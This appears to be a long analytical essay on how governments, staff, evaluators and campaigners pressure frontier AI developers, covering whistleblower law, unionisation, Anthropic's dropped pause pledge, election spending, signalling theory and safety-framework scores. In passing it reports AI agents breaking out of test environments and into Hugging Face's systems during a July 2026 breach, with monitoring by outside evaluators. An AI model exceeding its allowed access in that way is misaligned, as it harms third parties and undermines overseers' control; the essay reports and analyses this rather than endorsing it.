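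Outsiders are suspicious of the company because of its history. In April 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Most of the evidence for this fear comes from the dismissed researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noticed that OpenAI's current employees had not commented in public. Their silence fits the researchers' account but could have other causes.

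On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor models, support open discussion with outside researchers, set clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, and keep its promise to embed evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it announced a new agreement with METR. Under OpenAI's rules, however, Apollo Research may talk only to employees the company has approved.

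The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Their letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

### The cost of speaking up or leaving

Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest over several years, and someone who resigns usually loses the unvested shares. Suppose three researchers threaten to leave unless the developer publishes the incident report from the earlier example, which would cost it $20m. Replacing them would cost $10m each, or $30m in total, so the developer would publish if it believed them. But if each would forfeit $4m in shares, the developer may think there is only a one-half chance that they will leave. Its expected loss from refusing is then $15m,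 which is less than the cost of publishing, so it refuses. Employees on work visas risk even more, because losing the job may mean leaving the country.

Confidentiality duties continue after an employee leaves. A former researcher can say that a test of a model frightened them but usually can't publish the test, so the public has to judge the researcher's character instead of the evidence.

A researcher who resigns also stops seeing new evidence and can no longer argue against a bad decision from inside. The company may replace them with someone who objects less. Many people want these jobs, including people who hope to make the work safer, so most employees are easier to replace than the few with rare knowledge. Obsolete argues that AI workers' power is near its peak. If models take over more of the research, a developer will lose less when researchers walk out.

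### Whether safety staff should unionise

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that employees can reduce the risk to each of them by acting together. US labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Alexander thinks AI researchers would hardly need that protection, because companies can't afford to dismiss dozens of people who are each worth tens of millions of dollars.

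He would start with issues that affect both safety and work, such as audits, staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. Automation of AI research also threatens researchers' jobs, so that issue might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. Evidence from Meta gives this approach some support. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the collection of their computer-use data to train AI. Only 62 Meta employees were on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier", though the data petition had been open for weeks.

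Alexander suggests that unions at different companies could make deals with each other. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a model with less visible reasoning before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. *Unions for AI safety*, an earlier proposal, also describes strikes or slowdowns across several companies. Alexander notes that such deals get less antitrust scrutiny than deals between the companies. Courts exempt unions from antitrust law when they pursue their members' own interests without combining with employers, so a slowdown that executives had quietly encouraged might lose that protection.

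Labour law has other gaps. A company must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which models to build. The law doesn't cover supervisors, who may include people who lead research teams. An employer can also permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, although it can't formally dismiss them for striking. Alexander can answer that researchers' scarcity gives them more leverage than the law does, but this applies only to researchers who are hard to replace.

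A union might also want things that safety advocates oppose. A reply in *Unions for AI safety?* points out that many engineers may want faster development than their leaders do, because they find the work exciting or own shares. Some people left Google for OpenAI because they thought Google was too cautious. A small group organised around safety would avoid this problem, but it could not claim to speak for the whole staff.

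Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May 2026, which Obsolete calls a first at a frontier AI company. They opposed military use of the company's AI, but Google's Pentagon deal went ahead. The vote came too late to be a fair test of what a union could have won.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Employees can give an authority evidence that they can't put in a public letter. US trade-secret law protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Several other laws protect employees from dismissal, but none covers every serious safety concern.

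| Law | What an employee can report | To whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues | Covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| California's general whistleblower law | A suspected breach of any law | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Danger that breaks no law |
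| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Suspected fraud on shareholders and certain other frauds | Federal agencies, members of Congress or supervisors | Mainly covers listed companies, and safety only where it involves fraud |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Probably little use to staff in California |

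SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which meets one of the requests in the "Right to Warn" letter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has applied to Anthropic since it listed its shares in November 2026. An Anthropic employee who believes the company lied to investors about a safety test can now report it under that law.

None of the three American laws generally protects an employee who takes a concern to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR. This matters in the OpenAI case because the company objected partly to the researchers' contact with outsiders. Their internal complaints might qualify for protection under SB 53, since some of the researchers worked on the Hugging Face investigation. But they would have to show that the complaints contributed to their dismissal, and that they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a specific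 and substantial danger. A court might consider a warning about future model designs too general to meet that standard.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial dangers from AI even when no law had been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Even if it passed, the bill would mainly cover reports to government or within the company, so an employee would still need the developer's permission to speak frankly to an embedded evaluator.

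## The case that outsiders have little leverage and are losing it

Sceptics accept that governments, customers, evaluators and staff can sometimes hurt a developer that refuses their demands. But they doubt that the harm matters much to a company racing for an enormous market, and they expect it to matter less over time. Their argument has three steps, each about a different term in the concession condition, C ≤ pL + B.

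Competition between developers raises C, the cost of agreeing. When Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model in November 2026, he called it substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Producing evidence usually takes less time than that, but a thorough search for incidents may find faults that take weeks to fix.

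Large reserves make L, the loss from refusing, easier to bear. Anthropic held $131.8bn in cash before it sold any shares to the public, so the $500m loss in the earlier example would be less than 0.4% of that. A company that cares only about profit should still count the loss in full, but the loss no longer threatens its survival, so managers can risk refusing.

Political spending lowers the chance that a threat of regulation is carried out. A developer that expects its allies to defeat or dilute a disclosure law has less reason to publish anything before the law passes.

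### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without that commitment.

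Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but laboratory trials of the real danger took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

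The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

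Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises of a risk report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a breach of trust.

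The episode supports the sceptics' view that outsiders have little leverage over a company's conduct, because Anthropic needed no outsider's consent to drop the pledge and gave competition as its reason. It gives less support to their doubts about outsiders' ability to obtain evidence, because the new policy promises more reporting than the old one did. However, Anthropic still writes the reports, and its policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

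### SB 1047 and regulatory capture

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener had made many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

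In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he said this could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires disclosure but no independent audit. The industry's opposition may therefore have kept outsiders from getting audits, though it only delayed the disclosure law.

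*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is hard to classify by that definition because people disagree about whether the bill would have served the public, and outsiders can't tell how much the companies' objections influenced him.

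To learn how companies influence AI policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. The experts most often mentioned four mechanisms:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews): companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race.
- Advocacy (13): companies and their trade associations lobby officials directly.
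- Academic capture (10): companies fund researchers or lend them computing power that universities lack, which affects what they study.
- Information management (9): companies publicise good uses of AI and withhold facts about their models and training data.

Information management matters especially for safety evidence, because officials who have seen little evidence of danger have a weak case for a law requiring developers to produce more evidence.

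Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered the older worry that big companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues also found that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

The study counts the interviews in which each mechanism came up, so it can't show how well any of them works. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured US policy, and three states have since passed frontier safety laws.

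### Money in the 2026 elections

Two political networks spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with donations from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

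| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised before the general election | $125m | $80m |
| Spent | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8m against him | $15m for him |

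Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had also set up a super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but this is weak evidence of its influence because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Its best-known success was against Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the group's attacks had at first helped Bores by making him better known, but he lost his primary in June 2026. Public First outspent Leading the Future in that race, so money alone can't explain the result.

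Other results went against Leading the Future. Voters elected Wiener to Congress, along with Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. The network spent more than $2m on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. It also spent over $4.1m on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina. The larger figure in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch, is the total for two committees.

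Voters had turned against the industry by then. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that, by late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. If candidates fear voters more than donors, political spending lowers p by less than sceptics think.

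But a group that couldn't decide who was elected to the new Congress may still be able to stop a federal bill, which must pass both houses and survive any presidential veto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Congress can get evidence more easily than it can pass a law. A House committee can subpoena a developer's records without the agreement of the Senate or the president. Democrats won the House, and Greg Casar, who had already written to OpenAI about its agents, said the new majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas.

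Anthropic has donated enough money to advocates of stricter law for them to compete, so the industry does not seem united against regulation. But those advocates now rely on a developer they may one day want to investigate.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Litigation can make campaigning more expensive. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and in 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised the company, by NBC News' count. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home. It covered documents about SB 53, which Encode supported at the time, among other things. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, had to say which journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees it had talked to about the restructuring.

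Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics or coordinating with them. Encode and The Midas Project denied taking his money. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask who is helping the other side, but this interest doesn't obviously justify a request about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

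Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a handful of staff spends a far larger share of its budget answering a subpoena than OpenAI spends sending one. In Nash's terms, this lowers the group's outside option more than the company's. Groups may also avoid criticising a company that might demand their private messages. In this case, though, the campaigns continued. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the attorneys general attached their conditions to the restructuring a month later.

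### The closing-window argument

*AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* puts a 12-month limit on outsiders' remaining leverage. The managing partner of the investment firm Compound, who posts as mhdempsey, wrote it around the start of March 2026, just after employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

He argues that safety failed as a selling point, because users disliked preachy models and the companies that moved fastest won the market. After that, developers had to care about safety mainly because their researchers did, and those researchers were scarce. But models are learning to do more of the researchers' work, and he thinks safety researchers may stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months.

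In his view, stock market listings would take away the leverage outsiders still have. A listed company answers to hundreds of thousands of investors, and the products they hope will make the most money, such as autonomous agents, also take the longest to review for safety. He therefore wanted advocates to use the time before the listings to make safety part of what customers pay for, through certification, service contracts and liability for harm that no insurer will cover.

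Readers disputed both the deadline and the account of who had leverage. One complained that the essay didn't justify the number 12, and mhdempsey replied that it was "a barometer" based on when he expected the listings. Another thought safety researchers had never had any leverage. In this reader's view, companies fund safety work to please the star researchers who make models more capable, and the window will close only when AI can replace those researchers.

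A third reader said researchers had many options left. They could talk to local journalists, advise law firms that sue AI companies, publish forecasts that make investors more cautious, and study where developers get their money. A later comment, apparently by the same person, withdrew support for this advice. But the suggestion about law firms has some merit, because a court's power over a developer doesn't depend on researchers being hard to replace.

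Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Eleven days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out new restrictions on the company's work. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also decided to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. More than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects.

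*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose on news of the delay. If mhdempsey was right, they should have fallen. The rise counts against the strongest version of his argument, in which a listing ends all influence at once.

It doesn't refute the weaker claim that market pressure builds up over time. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's market value had already fallen from $2tn to about $1.3tn since its first day of trading. Its founders also control most of the votes, so shareholders couldn't have stopped the delay. A company with ordinary shares might behave differently, and so might Anthropic after several disappointing quarters.

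### What caused the concessions of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to embed evaluators and signed agreements with them in October and November. Anthropic then announced its delay. Sceptics have to explain why companies with so much money and so little to fear made any concessions. The main possible explanations are the agent incidents, the prospect of legal action, and pressure from campaigners and staff, and each should have left a different pattern.

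| Explanation | When companies would act | Which would do most | What they would offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent incidents | Soon after the July breach, or after finding incidents of their own | OpenAI | Investigations, better containment and monitoring |
| Prospect of legal action | Around investigations, subpoenas and elections | The company facing the most cases, OpenAI | Enough to satisfy officials, but little that a plaintiff could use |
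| Campaigners and staff | After resignations, open letters and public criticism | The company whose staff worry most, probably Anthropic | Outside access and a slower pace |

The incidents explain OpenAI's first steps well. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the breach, and their pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring began on the day the company took responsibility. But the pledges to embed evaluators came more than seven weeks later. Anthropic had reported far fewer incidents than OpenAI, yet it gave evaluators more access. Meta also reported an incident but didn't join the September pledges. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the November delay. He had reason to avoid alarming new shareholders, though a false denial could have led to a fraud claim.

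Legal pressure is a better explanation for the later concessions than for the earlier ones. European officials had sent their first formal requests in August, but California didn't serve its subpoena until after the September pledges. OpenAI announced its four agreements about two weeks after the Democrats' victory, on the day California sued. It kept tight control over contact with staff, as a company expecting lawsuits might. But it could have done so to protect trade secrets, and negotiations with four organisations probably began well before the election.

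Amodei's November proposals don't fit the legal explanation well. They would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal training, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. But a developer that expects a law anyway might want one that imposes its own practices on its rivals. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies doing this.

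The timing and content of Anthropic's September pledge are consistent with pressure from its staff. Jacob Coxon resigned days before the pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. A much larger share of staff signed the July open letter at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

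But Amodei had signed that letter too, so he may have been acting on his own beliefs. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described growing scrutiny before the sale. A promise of outside access could have reassured investors as well as staff.

OpenAI's staff had some influence, since Brockman dropped a planned $25m donation to Leading the Future after employees objected to its campaign against Bores. But the company dismissed three safety researchers during the autumn negotiations. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the same day, which suggests that rivalry can lead companies to copy each other's concessions as well as deter them from making any.

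Amodei encourages this kind of rivalry. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

The order of events rules out a few causes. California's lawsuit can't have caused the pledges, which were made two months earlier. Neither the lawsuit nor the election can have started Anthropic's interest in slowing down, because its 19 October roadmap already included plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

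The record can't fully separate the three explanations, because the July breach contributed to all of them. It led to the METR and Redwood report that shook Coxon, and it gave California's attorney general a case. Without the breach, the concessions would probably have been smaller or later. The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders and staff are the most likely reason Anthropic offered more than OpenAI, but that comparison covers only two companies. Minutes or messages from inside the companies would be better evidence than the order of public events.

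### How long leverage lasts after an incident

Advocates can point to the events of 2026 in reply to the sceptics. Leverage can return within weeks, even after falling for years, because an incident can suddenly raise p. In the earlier example, a developer would publish a $20m report to avoid a $500m loss only if p was at least 0.04. Suppose an incident raises p from 0.02 to 0.16, and p then halves every four months as attention fades. After eight months p is back at 0.04, so a developer that can stall for longer than that never has to publish.

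Advocates who have already written down what they want are more likely to get an answer in time. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act already had a draft, so they could introduce it two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach. The bill then had to wait for a hearing, whereas California's attorney general didn't need a new law.

Public concern also has to matter to politicians. HR NEWS notes that polls show widespread wariness of AI, but that voters don't yet rank AI among the issues that decide their votes. A member of Congress who expects voters to forget the breach has less reason to spend months on a difficult bill or investigation.

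Finally, the evidence must still exist when someone with the power to demand it does so. The new House majority takes office in January 2027, almost six months after the breach. Its committees will have more records to subpoena if OpenAI has kept those that 15 states told it to preserve.

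## Whether the signals that outsiders obtain are informative

In 2026, subpoenas, surveys, a share sale and negotiations over access all got frontier developers to release something about safety. People who agree about how much leverage this took can still disagree about how informative the releases were. Supporters of public campaigns can count a published safety framework as a success because it gives them a promise to hold the company to. Supporters of independent evaluation doubt that anyone can judge that promise without seeing the logs. A sceptic can accept that outsiders often get what they ask for but argue that developers release only information that would look the same however careless they were.

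### When a signal separates safe developers from unsafe ones

Suppose outsiders ask each developer to let an inspector examine its test environments. Passing costs a safe developer c_S, mostly in staff time. It costs an unsafe developer more, c_U, because it has to repair its environments before the inspector arrives. R is the reward for passing, such as new customers or an avoided lawsuit. If developers care only about money, the safe one takes part when R is at least c_S, and the unsafe one stays away when R is less than c_U. The inspection tells them apart when both are true:

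c_S ≤ R < c_U

Suppose that taking part in an evaluation costs a safe developer $20m and an unsafe one $50m. A reward of $30m separates the two, because only the safe developer gains by taking part. With a reward of $10m neither takes part, and with $60m both do. When both take part, an outsider who initially thought that half of all developers were safe has no reason to change that estimate after seeing a pass.

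Stronger pressure can therefore make a signal less informative. The reward for conceding, R, is the right-hand side of the concession condition, pL + B. If the threatened loss L is $500m and there is no other benefit (B = 0), R is $30m when p, the chance that the advocate carries out the threat, is 0.06, and $60m when p is 0.12. At the higher reward, every company agrees to an inspection, so the advocate can no longer tell from their agreement which ones to trust.

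That may still be a good result, because the repairs reduce risk. Suppose they cut the unsafe developer's yearly chance of a serious escape from 10% to 2%. If the reward for passing the inspection is $30m, that developer skips it and leaves the holes open, but if the reward is $60m, it closes them. A regulator may prefer the higher reward, while a customer choosing between the two developers would prefer the lower one, because only the safe developer then passes. If the signal is a document that changes nothing inside the company, the higher reward achieves nothing. An advocate with spare leverage can also ask for a stricter inspection. If that costs the two developers $40m and $100m, a $60m reward is again enough for only the safe one.

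Nobody knows these costs precisely, and real developers don't fall into two groups. If customers notice that every developer passes, they may also stop paying extra for a pass, which lowers the reward R. A fine, however, stays the same even if nobody learns much from the inspection.

Cheaper imitation has the same effect as stronger pressure. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who use AI to produce work that others judge them by, and finds that this can lead good and bad senders to produce the same work. This could clearly happen with safety documents. If an unsafe developer can use a language model to draft a convincing safety plan, and its cost c_U falls from $50m to $25m, a reward of $30m no longer separates safe developers from unsafe ones.

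In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two further problems. An aggressive state could make large sacrifices to look restrained if it expected to gain far more later, and a state that is sincere today may change its leaders or intentions. Both problems probably apply to companies too. A developer that expects to dominate an enormous market could justify spending heavily to look careful. One that is careful now may be less so under a new chief executive, so a signal sent once becomes weaker evidence over time.

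### What outsiders can infer from silence

Outsiders can sometimes learn what a company knows without a costly signal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that sceptical buyers can make a seller disclose everything it knows, even if no law requires it. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later, but it may say as little as it likes. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If it says nothing, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

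If this result held for AI, customers would assume that a developer that said nothing about escapes from its test environments had the worst possible record. Every developer with a better record would publish it, and outsiders wouldn't need subpoenas to get it. Frontier developers plainly don't behave this way, and each assumption behind the result helps explain why.

Grossman assumes that disclosure costs almost nothing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia with showing that when disclosure does cost something, sellers below a certain quality don't disclose. Suppose developers' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each point that customers credit a developer with is worth $1m to it. If publishing costs $10m, a developer at 20 nets $10m by publishing. It would get the same by staying silent,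 because the silent developers lie between 0 and 20 and customers credit them with the average, 10. Developers above 20 therefore publish and those below don't. If publishing costs $30m, perhaps because a plaintiff could use the record, the cut-off rises to 60, and the silent developers include some fairly careful companies as well as the worst ones.

Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can hide bad news if buyers think the sellers may not have any information. Suppose four of ten developers have searched their logs, found nothing serious and said so. Two have found something and kept quiet, and four have never looked. Outsiders see six silent developers and can't tell which two are hiding something. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) adds that part of the problem is that a seller can't prove it has no more evidence.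 A demand for incident reports should therefore also require developers to search for incidents and say how they searched.

The audience also has to be sceptical of silence, and people often aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator may be warier than a participant in an experiment, but outsiders rarely get feedback on a developer's silence until something goes wrong.

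Finally, buyers must be able to check the claim. Grossman writes that a doctor can state which medical school he attended, but that a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. "Our models are safe" is also too vague. "We searched these transcripts and found four break-ins" is more specific, but an outsider needs access to the transcripts to check it.

Grossman's remedy for unverifiable quality is a warranty against an outcome that everyone can observe. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down. Likewise, a developer could promise $10m to any organisation whose systems its agents break into. If a careful developer expects two break-ins and a careless one expects five, the promise would cost them $20m and $50m, as in the first example. But someone has to notice the break-in and trace it to the right company, which took OpenAI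 and Hugging Face several days in July 2026. Grossman also assumes that breakdowns depend only on quality, but a careful developer that runs many tests might have more break-ins than a careless one that runs few. Finally, a company couldn't fully honour a warranty against a catastrophe if the damages exceeded its assets.

### How easily a developer can fake a signal

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) proposes several criteria for judging what AI developers say and do. These include what a developer gives up to send a signal, whether the signal means different things to different audiences, and how its meaning may change once people reward it. The most useful criterion for outsiders is how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it is supposed to show.

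Rosenstock's examples come from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow gazelle can hardly imitate. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours and get the same protection. Rosenstock argues that a signal that is easy to copy can also be reliable if sending it is burdensome for copiers but manageable for honest senders.

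A developer can also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by publicising a good result on one test and leaving out a bad result on a related one. Rosenstock warns against assuming bad intentions. The people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, but the principles may still not be reliable evidence of what the company will do.

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as evidence of safety when it does little to demonstrate or improve safety. It doesn't require bad faith. An outsider can look for it by asking whether a careless developer would have done the same thing and whether the activity reduced any risk. An inspection that every developer passes after making repairs doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, but it isn't safety-washing, because the repairs reduce risk. A set of principles that any company could publish and none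 has to follow is probably safety-washing.

The table applies the test of faking to five common signals.

| Signal | How a careless developer could imitate it | What makes imitation costly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Make promises too vague to break | Fines or bad publicity for breaking precise ones |
| System card | Choose easy tests and leave out bad results | Outsiders can repeat some tests once the model is on sale |
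| Securities filing | List every conceivable risk | Lawsuits over material facts that are false or missing |
| Outside assessment | Pick a lenient evaluator or a narrow question | A strict evaluator may publish bad findings |
| Delayed release | Delay a model that wasn't ready to sell | Lost revenue, if the model was ready |

A signal can become easier to fake after people start to rely on it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. British colonial officials reportedly encouraged people to breed cobras by paying for dead ones. A scorecard that rewards developers for having a whistleblowing policy will lead more of them to adopt one, whether or not anyone dares to use it. Using several measures makes faking harder, because a company has to satisfy all of them.

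### What safety frameworks commit developers to

The most detailed study of a single kind of signal is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. It covers the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. Six others, including Mistral, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

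Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who oversees the work. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers made the first assessments and two others reviewed them.

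| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
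| Best provisions combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. The last row gives a fairer comparison, since a company that copied the best provision anyone had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the gap must come from companies' choices, especially in governance, where they could copy many examples from banks and airlines.

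Many of the promises were too vague for an outsider to catch a company breaking them. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. On pausing development, many wrote only that they might consider it. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators report without interference, so the publication rights in the autumn 2026 agreements are an advance, at least in writing.

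Some frameworks became vaguer over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a promise in its framework to share test results. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. If one company lowers its standards, others with a similar rule can do the same without violating their frameworks.

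On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the leading five. Those companies may have good ideas, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that they face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they give up less by publishing an ambitious document. If so, the separating condition would fail in practice, because the strongest promises would come from the companies that least expect to have to keep them.

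The study has limits, most of which it states. It scored documents, not behaviour, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. It checked whether a process existed but not how good it was. Meta came out just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, from before it dropped its pledge to pause.

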